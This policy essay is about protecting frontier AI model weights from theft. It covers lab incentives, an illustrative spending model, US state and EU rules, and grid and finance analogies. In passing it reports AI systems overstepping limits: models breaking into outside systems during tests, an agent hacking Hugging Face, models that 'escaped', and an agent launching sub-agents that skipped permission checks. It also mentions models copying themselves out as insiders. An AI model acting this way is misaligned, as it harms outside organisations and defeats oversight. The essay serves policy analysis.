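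A lab can have good reasons to revise its own rules. Anthropic delayed one project to work on weaknesses it judged more urgent, which may have made the weights safer. But outsiders can't easily tell a sensible change from a convenient one. thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions about releases so far, but expects any frontier lab to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. thezvi would permit changes but set a much higher bar for them, especially when a release is pending, though nobody can hold a company to that bar if it writes, interprets and amends its own rule.

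### The case for leaving it to the labs

Besides a commercial motive to protect its weights, a lab has engineers who know where the copies are, how the training cluster works and which restrictions would stop research altogether. A regulator would need years to learn as much, and the systems would have changed by then.

Labs can also change their defences quickly, as Anthropic did in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team concluded in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its own staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older monitoring could not handle. Anthropic made hardening a company-wide priority, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, taking some researchers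 off training, and pausing most new product features. Teams could return to their usual work only after meeting strict criteria, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to authenticate to each other. These steps make theft harder, and the company took them within a few months. A legislature could hardly have drafted a rule in that time. A rule that fixed the order of work might even have forced the company to finish its isolated prototype before fixing simpler weaknesses.

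However, Anthropic began this effort only after its exposure had outgrown its defences, and the effort missed the environments where the company and its partners test models. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, because a contractor's environment was open to the internet by mistake. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence there. The tests did not expose weights, but they show that a capable and motivated security team can overlook a whole category of risk, which is a reason to have someone else check as well.

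Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more on security and "should frankly be required to" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). In her view, their security spending does not match what they say about the danger of their models.

### The racing argument

Competition is one explanation for that mismatch. According to Rosen, better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access. Mehta reports that these measures could slow model development. Each lab may therefore choose weaker security than it would if all labs had to improve together.

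Anthropic gives this problem as the reason for its 2026 rewrite. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. It would have to judge both conditions itself, often with little information about what its rivals are doing.

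The argument that competition leads labs to neglect safety is weaker for weight security than for other kinds of safety work. A lab that spends months testing whether its model is dangerous gives rivals time to catch up. A lab that secures its weights also loses time, but it prevents rivals from catching up immediately by stealing them. Competition therefore gives labs a reason to protect their weights as well as a reason to hurry. However, the delay is certain and immediate, while a theft is only possible and may never be discovered, so managers under pressure are likely to worry more about the delay.

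Labs do sometimes accept delays, as Anthropic did when it put off training a base model so that it could strengthen its safeguards. In December 2026, EconoTimes reported in a headline beside its article *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) that the company had postponed its next frontier training run until at least January 2027. Competition has not made caution impossible, at least for a lab near the front, but it is harder to say what a lab that was losing would do.

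If racing is the problem, a rule that binds every competitor is a natural remedy, because no lab then falls behind the others by complying. Anthropic writes that third parties with authority over all relevant developers would probably apply its recommendations best, and it has proposed legislation (Anthropic, 2026). But an American rule would not bind Chinese developers. A lab that worries mainly about them could see the rule as the same unilateral delay, imposed on a whole country instead of one lab. How serious this is depends on how much the rule would slow American labs and on whether better security keeps American models out of Chinese hands.

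### How much security a lab would choose to buy

Even without a race, a lab has a reason to buy less security than society needs. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb set out the standard economic model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Each extra dollar a company spends on protection lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before, and the company should stop when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected losses.

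In one simple version, the probability of a breach is v/(az + 1), where z is spending on security, v is the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing, and a measures how well the spending works. Suppose v is 0.4 and a is 1 per $100 million. The first $100 million then lowers the chance of losing the weights from 40% to 20%, and the second lowers it only to about 13%.

If a theft would cause a loss L, the total expected cost is the spending plus the remaining expected loss, or z + Lv/(az + 1). This total is lowest when az + 1 equals the square root of avL. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $10 billion in lost business and would cost society, including the lab, $100 billion.

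| Loss taken into account | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own loss, $10 billion | About $530 million | 6.3% |
| Society's loss, $100 billion | $1.9 billion | 2% |

These inputs are invented, and only the pattern matters. The lab spends more than half a billion dollars and makes no mistake, yet leaves the chance of theft about three times as high as society would want. Raising its spending to $1.9 billion would cost it another $1.37 billion and cut society's expected loss by about $4.3 billion. The lab's own expected loss would fall by only about $430 million, so its shareholders would have good reason to refuse. Even when everyone's losses are included, the best choice leaves a 2% risk, because removing the rest would cost more than it saved.

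Racing widens the gap. If each dollar of security also costs the lab a dollar in delayed progress, its optimal spending falls to about $350 million and the remaining risk rises to 8.9%.

The result depends heavily on how much of the harm falls on the lab. If the lab would bear $50 billion of the $100 billion in harm from a theft, it would choose to spend about $1.3 billion and leave a risk of 2.8%, close to what society would want. The case for a mandate is therefore weak if a stolen model mainly hurts the company that trained it, but much stronger if a foreign government is likely to use the model against hospitals or power companies, because the lab would not bear most of those losses.

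The model treats the attacker as fixed, although a state that wants the weights badly enough can respond to better defences with a larger operation. It also covers only one lab at a time. If a rival stores an equally capable AI model carelessly, a spy can steal that one instead, and much of the first lab's spending does not benefit society. Finally, the model assumes that the company knows its chance of a breach and would find out if one happened, neither of which is true of weight theft.

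Its smooth curve may be the most misleading part. Moderate improvements might do almost nothing to stop a state until a lab has closed nearly every route. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only a $5 billion program would make any difference, and that it would cut the chance of theft from 40% to 5%. The program would save society $35 billion in expected losses but save the lab only $3.5 billion, so the lab would pay only for protection against criminals. The reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly that level, although the technical difficulty of SL4 could explain their position just as well.

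## What the law already requires of labs

If a lab on its own would protect its weights less than society needs, a law can require more. The laws passed so far do this only weakly. California and New York require large labs to describe how they secure their weights and to do what they describe. The European Union (EU) requires labs to have "adequate" security, and a voluntary code explains what that involves. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements with labs.

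| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Duty on weight security | Who checks | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a security framework and follow it | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but "in detail" | A new state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
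| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Ensure "adequate" cybersecurity | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign it | Protect at least against organised non-state attackers and insiders | AI Office | None of its own |

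### California and New York: a duty to describe

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it protects "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders.

SB 53 doesn't require a particular level of security. A lab that promised only SL2 and delivered it would comply in full. But breaking a published commitment violates the law, so a voluntary commitment is enforceable while it remains in place. The lab can weaken the commitment at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic's decision in 2025 to stop promising protection against sophisticated insiders.

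This also gives labs a reason to be vague, because a precise promise is easier to break. A lab may black out details to protect its cybersecurity, as long as it explains what kind of information it removed and keeps the full version for five years.

The word "unreleased" is also unclear because SB 53 does not define it. It could mean any weights that the lab has not published for download, which would cover nearly every commercial model, or only the weights of models that customers cannot use yet. Cloud companies that only store another developer's weights have no duties under the law. If they also train frontier models, their frameworks have to cover only those models.

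SB 53 does not require a lab to report every theft of model weights. A theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it without hurting anyone, the lab would not have to report the theft under this clause, even if it had detected it. Another clause covers harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, but it also applies only after the harm has occurred. A lab has 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

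SB 53 doesn't assign any official to inspect a lab's defences. Labs must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. Only the Attorney General can sue, and would probably learn of a broken security promise from an employee. The law protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report violations. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to these duties, and a much smaller share for the leading labs. A fine that small is unlikely to change a lab's security budget, although a public lawsuit might drive away customers or investors.

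New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature first passed required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. That would have let the state act against a lab with poor security, whatever the lab had promised. Lawmakers later agreed to changes, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the changes also cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving a limit of $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one.

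The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's wording on weights almost exactly. It keeps the narrow definition of a reportable theft but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The main difference is that New York is creating an office for frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and will charge the labs for the office's costs. The office can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. But the act gives it no explicit power to send examiners into a lab, as a bank supervisor can, or to set a minimum level of security.

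*An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate in May, would go further by requiring the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Another Gounardes bill with the same title concerns outside verifiers who would check whether a lab follows its framework. Even if the first bill passed, its deadline falls more than a year after early 2027, when Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams.

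The federal government may try to remove the state laws before they become stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. If it did, the duty to publish and follow a security framework could disappear with no federal duty to replace it.

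### The European Union: a duty to be secure

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. A lab could therefore follow its own framework perfectly and still break the law if the framework were too weak.

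The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who led drafting of the code's security chapter assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to stay focused on frontier models.

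It is less clear whether the act covers internal models. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the act's explanatory text, calls for protection along the model's entire lifecycle "if appropriate", and the code also covers development. A lab that plans to sell a model in Europe should therefore start protecting it well before launch. A model that a lab keeps only for its own research could be the one most worth stealing, but it may fall outside the act entirely.

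The word "adequate" is too vague to guide an engineer, so the code of practice fills in the detail. Companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Article 55 still binds Meta, which must show by other means that its security is adequate.

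#### Which attackers the code covers

Under the code, each lab sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The code describes the non-state outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the lab. RAND's SL3 should stop a similar class of attacker.

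The code describes these attackers by their people, time and money, so the standard rises as their tools improve. Ten professionals with a 2026 model that finds software flaws can do far more than ten could when the EU published the code in July 2025. A lab whose defences met the goal then may need better ones now, even though the text hasn't changed.

The code does not name states, but a regulator could argue that they are among the "expected" attackers, especially when a lab has publicly said that it expects them. Anthropic has said this, though it puts the most capable state attackers outside the scope of its current protections. However, the code lets each lab write its own security goal, and a lab could argue that nobody can yet meet a goal that includes top intelligence services. Unless the AI Office rejects that argument, the European duty extends only to about SL3.

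The code may be stricter about insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. Its definition of insiders includes senior managers, senior researchers, infiltrators and AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. The ASL-3 standard excludes insiders whom Anthropic considers sophisticated, which could easily include a senior researcher with deep knowledge of its systems. Anthropic signed the code, so the AI Office could reasonably ask how the company reconciles the two.

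#### What signatories have to do

The code also lists specific measures. A lab must keep a register of every device and location that holds its unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and check at least every six months who and what has access to them. It must run background checks on people who could read or change the weights, and harden the software interfaces to them, for example by limiting output. The list includes confidential computing, which RAND expects only at SL4 and above, but the code requires it only "as appropriate". A lab may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains the choice to the AI Office.

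The code exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This follows the argument that keeping weights secret achieves little once a free equivalent exists. With Chinese open-weight models now close to the frontier, the exemption could cover everything except a lab's newest models. The code does not explain how to compare capability when a model trails the best open one in general ability but is better at finding software flaws.

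Before selling a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on its security goal and defences, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's. It may remove only what national security law forbids it to share. This gives the office much more information than the public gets from an American framework, but it also creates a collection of documents that would interest spies. Signatories must report a theft of weights within five days of learning of it or reasonably suspecting it, even if nobody has been harmed.

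#### How Europe has enforced the rules so far

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, enough to affect a security budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the act's designers meant the powers to escalate, starting with requests for information. The Commission can fine a lab for incomplete or misleading answers.

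The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the office had asked companies about security, among other subjects. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests followed two incidents in the summer, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office had found them insufficient.

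On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations. These cases concern models that escaped rather than weights that were stolen, so they will test the AI Office's powers more than its view of weight security. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such incidents.

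The AI Office may also lack the people to judge defences against serious attackers. Soares found it had 145 staff in July 2026, with 38 on its safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. They oversee everything the act requires of general-purpose models, and security is a small part of that.

### The June 2026 executive order

The US federal government took a voluntary approach in an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the order puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Agencies will use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy may let the NSA use realistic targets and methods, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold for covered models makes sense.

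The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws and directs the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting criminals who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution might deter some criminals, but it would deter few foreign intelligence officers, and it does not pressure labs to fix weak defences.

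This arrangement does not require labs to protect their weights. A company could learn that its model is among the most dangerous at hacking, decline to share it and leave its security unchanged without breaking any rule in the order. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the order also leaves questions of liability, confidentiality and intellectual property protection unsettled.

The order adds to testing agreements that labs had already made with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving CAISI early access to their models. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. The tests the article describes examine what a model can do and how easily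 someone can get around its safeguards, but not whether a thief could reach the weights. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a future administration could end the testing.

The order may be more useful as a foundation for a later mandate. Lawmakers who want to require expensive protection must decide which models need it, and a computing threshold is a crude way to choose. A government test of hacking ability would be more precise, and Congress could impose security duties on the developers of models labeled "covered". The label would still miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens or doing AI research.

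In July 2026, Soares reported that US lawmakers wanted developers to build in a kill switch that could suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk. This could help a lab stop its own model from misbehaving, but it would not stop a stolen copy running on someone else's chips, so it cannot substitute for a duty to protect the weights.

### What designation as critical infrastructure would change

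A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The president decides which sectors to designate. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four tests for that decision: the assets provide common functions, so that they form a recognisable sector; disrupting them would have debilitating effects; existing rules fail to manage the sector's risks; and the sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

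In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that AI passes all four. Its paper, *The Invisible Backbone*, defines the sector broadly, to include model developers and their weights, data centers, chipmakers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The paper points out that the military, banks and power companies already use AI, and that many of their systems rely on the same few models, so one compromised model could affect them all. It also cites Iran's attack on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 as evidence that hostile states already see AI infrastructure as a target.

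The group cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI several times a week or daily. That shows AI use is common, but not that the government would be crippled without it. The case is stronger for military operations, where AI already helps to select targets.

The government considered designating space systems and the bioeconomy as critical infrastructure sectors, but left both out when it renewed the framework in 2024. Officials explained that space was already part of many sectors, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI has distinctive risks, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights, and that no existing authority manages them at the necessary scale. This answers the objection raised against the bioeconomy fairly well, but the one raised against space is harder to dismiss, because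 the group's own evidence shows AI spreading through finance, energy and defence, each of which already has a lead agency.

#### A lead agency, but no binding standard

If the president designated AI as critical infrastructure, the sector would get a lead agency, called a Sector Risk Management Agency, to coordinate with companies and the rest of government. AI would enter the national risk plan that goes to the president every two years, and the agency could identify the most important companies for priority help. Under the proposal, intelligence agencies would also assess threats to the sector and share what they legally can. According to the proposal, designation would probably bring AI companies under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which would be the main new obligation on them.

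None of this would require a lab to reach SL3, let alone SL4. The lead agency could help the industry write security standards, but the president cannot create enforceable duties for private companies by designating a critical infrastructure sector. Utilities must follow the CIP standards because Congress passed a separate law giving FERC authority over grid reliability. Americans for Responsible Innovation separately asks Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force that would audit the physical, digital and personnel security of AI data centers, and develop enforceable standards with the companies.

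#### Whether stolen weights fit the definition

Copying a model neither disables nor destroys it, so the 2001 definition, read literally, does not describe the theft of weights.

Supporters of designation can reasonably reply that the definition determines which systems qualify, not which threats the government may address once they do. The defense industry is already a designated sector, and design theft is one of its main security problems. If AI services qualified because the country could not do without them, the lead agency could work on protecting the weights too. A state might also use a stolen model to disable a power grid, though in that case the grid is the infrastructure that fails.

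The definition is a poor fit for the models that most need protection. A public model that thousands of companies rely on may well be vital. A new model that a lab uses only for its own research may be worth more to a thief, but its loss would not be debilitating in the sense the law requires, because hardly anyone outside the lab would notice if it stopped working.

Designation could also push a lead agency towards the wrong priority. An agency that has to keep AI services running would want backup sites and spare copies, which make theft easier. Congress could avoid this by passing a law that directly requires labs to protect weights, based on what a model can do. The EU required labs to secure their models without first classifying the labs as critical infrastructure.

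## How binding security standards are written

If a law ordered labs to protect their weights, someone other than lawmakers would have to write the detailed requirements. Who writes them affects how strict they are and how quickly they can change. On the power grid, companies draft their own security rules and vote on them before a public agency approves them. In finance, regulators write most of the rules, but a private council writes one of the most detailed standards, and several sets of rules can cover the same bank.

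### How the grid's rules became mandatory

In 1965, a power failure in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. As Mitch and colleagues recount, the government investigation recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led to the creation of NERC. NERC could not compel anyone to follow its rules, and some companies did not fully comply. It eventually asked Congress for legal backing, but Congress acted only after the grid's largest blackout, in 2003. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made reliability standards enforceable, and FERC approved the first CIP standards in early 2008.

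The 2003 blackout began with power lines touching trees and a failed alarm system, not an attack. Congress was fixing grid reliability in general and allowed the standards to cover cybersecurity too. Lawmakers would have to justify a mandate for model weight security without a larger reform to attach it to.

### The making of one grid standard

The 2005 act splits the work between NERC and FERC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Cybersecurity*, FERC can approve a standard that NERC proposes or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to address a particular subject, but it cannot write the standard itself. A NERC team of industry specialists writes the draft. Companies then comment and vote on it, and it needs a two-thirds majority to pass. Votes are weighted so that no one part of the industry dominates.

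The standard on internal network monitoring, CIP-015, shows how long this takes. Earlier CIP standards concentrated on the edge of a utility's protected network. If an intruder got past the edge, for example through a supplier with legitimate access, no standard required the utility to watch what happened inside. CIP-015 requires utilities to monitor for unusual activity inside the network, keep the relevant data, and protect it from being erased by an intruder. Each utility chooses its own methods.

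| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | FERC orders NERC to write a standard by July 2024 |
| April to May 2023 | NERC consults on the scope |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | Companies comment on a first draft |
| March 2024 | Companies reject a new draft, with 48.5% in favor |
| April 2024 | Companies approve a revised draft, with 76.6% in favor |
| June 2024 | NERC sends the standard to FERC |
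| June 2025 | FERC approves it and orders NERC to extend it |
| August 2026 | FERC approves the extended version |
| October 2028 | The first duties take effect, at control centers |
| October 2031 | All the duties are in effect |

Most of the drafting dates come from *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standards* (2024) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. The compliance dates and the account of the extended version's approval come from *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) by Dragos, a company that sells network monitoring to utilities.

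The industry used its vote to narrow the rule. According to *CIP-015* (2024), by the consultancy Ampere Industrial Security, the first draft also covered systems that control access to the network and to buildings, including those outside the protected network. NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2023-03 Internal Network Security Monitoring* (2024) explains that the drafting team decided to start again with a separate standard after the January comments. About 102 companies commented on the March draft, which failed. The version that passed six weeks later covered only the protected network.

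FERC objected to that limit, reasoning in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) that an attacker who takes over an access-control system can use it to enter the protected network as a trusted user. Utility trade associations replied that their members lacked the money, equipment and staff to monitor these systems too. They also warned that running several monitoring tools would flood analysts with false alarms, and asked for a study first. FERC approved the narrow standard so that work on it could begin, but gave NERC 12 months to extend it to access-control systems. As a result, monitoring of these systems at control centers will begin in October 2029, a year after monitoring of the networks they guard.

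Writing and approving the first version took 29 months. Utilities then have another 39 months before the first duties bind them, and most other sites have longer. NERC's *Implementation Plan* gives practical reasons for the wait: few vendors sell the necessary sensors, and some power plants may have to shut down while engineers install them. Labs similarly lack monitoring inside their training clusters. But there are few labs, and they do not run decades-old power plants, so they could probably install monitoring faster once someone had written the rule.

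#### A rule that outlived its technology

Virtualization lets one physical computer run several virtual machines, each of which works like a separate computer. It was already routine in ordinary data centers in 2016, but the CIP standards were written for physical devices behind a fixed perimeter. According to another IESO summary from 2024, the formal request to update the standards came in March 2016. NERC published five drafts between January 2021 and November 2023, and companies approved the last changes in April 2024.

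FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved the 11 revised standards in March 2026. They become binding in July 2028, but utilities can adopt them as early as six months after the order takes effect. FERC expects virtualization to bring significant security benefits, so the old wording had unintentionally discouraged a useful protection for about a decade.

The same order dealt with equipment that cannot meet a requirement. Since 2008, a utility with such equipment has been able to apply for an exception if it offers comparable protection by other means. NERC wanted to let utilities make these exceptions without applying. FERC accepted this but objected that neither it nor NERC would know how utilities were using the exceptions. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria, require utilities to report each use, and send FERC a yearly summary.

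A rule for weights would need a similar clause, because some protections depend on chips that do not exist yet. If labs could grant themselves exceptions without telling anyone, they would largely decide for themselves which protections to use.

### Which grid systems escape the strict rules

The CIP standards sort a utility's computer systems into high, medium and low impact, according to what they do and how much damage their failure could cause. High-impact systems run the largest control centers. Medium-impact systems include those at very large power plants and important substations. Everything else on the bulk power system is low impact and has far fewer requirements. CIP-015, for example, does not apply to low-impact systems, or to medium-impact systems that outsiders cannot reach over a network. The federal standards do not cover local distribution lines, which carry electricity to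 homes.

The tiers focus effort where one failure would do the most harm, but an attacker can choose many small targets. The main threshold for power plants is 1,500 megawatts, so ten 400-megawatt plants would all fall below it, even though they produce 4,000 megawatts together. In 2019, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the analysis behind the threshold had not considered a coordinated attack on scattered targets. It recommended that FERC assess that risk and reconsider the threshold if necessary.

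FERC has since strengthened the lowest tier without abolishing it. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) describes new rules on suppliers' remote access to these systems. In March 2026, more than six years after GAO's warning, FERC (2026) approved further controls to reduce the risk of coordinated attacks on low-impact systems. They include protection for remote users' passwords and detection of intruders.

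Tiers based on the size of a site would work badly for weights. A small power plant controls only its own output, so an attacker must compromise many of them to cause a large blackout, but a thief who breaks into one small server holding a complete copy of the weights gets the whole model. Any tiers should therefore depend on the model's capability and apply to every copy, including checkpoints, backups and copies at cloud companies.

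### Several rule-makers in finance

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required US financial regulators to set standards for protecting customers' data. Each regulator did so for the companies it oversees. States, the EU and the payment card industry later added their own rules.

| Rule and who must follow it | Who writes it | What it specifies | Main revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency guidelines, for US banks | Federal bank regulators | A written security program that the board approves, based on the bank's own assessment of its risks | Issued in 2001, with additions in 2004 and 2005 |
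| Safeguards Rule, for US financial companies that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers | Federal Trade Commission | A similar program, plus encryption, multifactor login and regular testing | Issued in 2002, rewritten in 2021, with a duty to report breaches added in 2023 |
| Part 500, for companies that New York's financial regulator licenses | New York Department of Financial Services | A security chief, multifactor login, limits on powerful accounts, and extra duties for the largest companies | In force since 2017, with a major amendment in 2023 |
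| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for EU financial companies | EU legislators, with details from regulators | Risk management, testing, incident reports and control of technology suppliers | Adopted in 2022, in application since January 2025 |
| Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), for companies that handle card data | A council that the card networks founded | Twelve detailed requirements | First issued in 2004, with a new version about every two years up to 2024 |

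A large bank with customers in New York and Europe may have to follow four of these five standards. Where they differ, it usually follows the strictest. Part 500 requires companies to review who has access to their systems at least once a year. PCI DSS requires a review every six months, as does DORA for the most important systems. For a bank subject to all three, the simplest approach is probably to review everything every six months. Overlap can raise standards, but it also makes the bank prove the same thing to several authorities in different forms. American labs already face rules from California, New York and the EU, so they may end up in the same position even if Congress never acts.

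#### A mandate without a government

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, is binding although no legislature wrote it. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require the banks that process card payments to follow it, and those banks require the same of shops by contract. A shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards, which few could survive. Mitch and colleagues explain that the industry created the standard in response to widespread fraud, because one careless company could expose everyone else's customers.

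Frontier labs also depend on a few suppliers. Cloud companies or chipmakers could write security terms into their contracts with labs without waiting for Congress. But they have less incentive than the card networks did, because card fraud threatened public trust in cards, and cards were the networks' whole business. A cloud company earns money from hosting a lab's models and would bear little of the harm if a foreign state used a stolen one. Several cloud companies also develop frontier models, so they would be writing rules for their competitors.

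#### Flexible and detailed rules have converged

The FTC's original Safeguards Rule let companies choose nearly all their security measures. The FTC's 2021 rewrite required specific ones, and New York's 2023 amendment to its cybersecurity regulation also added detail. Detailed standards, meanwhile, have become more flexible. PCI DSS now lets a company replace a listed measure with its own if it can show that the replacement meets the same objective. NERC also wrote more of its virtualization standards around security objectives, so that the standards could adapt to newer technology.

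Regulators found that they needed both specific requirements and flexibility in how to meet them, whether they began with broad duties or detailed rules. An AI regulator could save some years by starting with both.

### One requirement, three ways

Privileged accounts let their users do things ordinary users cannot, such as change security settings, give other people access, or copy protected files. A thief who takes over one may not need to get past any other defense. The grid and financial rules all address these accounts, but in very different ways.

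A prescriptive rule specifies the security measures a company must take. PCI DSS requires administrators to use multifactor login for systems that hold card data. The CIP standards require a utility to begin removing a dismissed employee's access and to cut off remote access within 24 hours. An outcome-based rule sets a result for the company to achieve. Under the interagency guidelines, a bank must consider controls that let only authorized people reach customer data, and adopt the ones that suit its size and risks. A risk-tiered rule requires more of some companies or systems than of others. Under Part 500, every company with full duties must limit its privileged accounts, but only the largest must also monitor activity on those accounts and use special software to manage them.

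The same duty could take any of these forms for weights. The wording below is invented for comparison.

| Style | Possible rule for weights | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Two employees, each with a hardware security key, must approve every session that can read the weights | An inspector can check the logs in a day | It does not cover an AI agent that works through an approved session |
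| Outcome-based | No single person or program can copy the weights out, even with stolen passwords | It covers AI agents and methods nobody has thought of yet | An inspector needs skilled test attackers to judge whether it is true |
| Risk-tiered | The two-employee rule applies to any model that is more capable than the best open-weight model | It concentrates effort on the models most worth stealing | Someone has to compare the models and reclassify them promptly |

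The prescriptive version has a weakness similar to the one virtualization exposed in the grid's CIP standards. Those standards described devices, and then utilities wanted to use computers that existed only as software. A rule that describes employees could similarly fail as AI agents take over administrative work. At Anthropic, an agent has already launched other agents that skipped permission checks on a sensitive cluster.

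In interviews with Mitch and colleagues, a security manager who works under the rules for classified information found prescriptive standards easier to understand and follow. Other experts called them too rigid, and one warned that companies start treating a completed checklist as proof that they are secure. Under flexible rules, a company can use its discretion to underinvest in security, so someone must review each company's plan, and two reviewers may disagree about what is enough.

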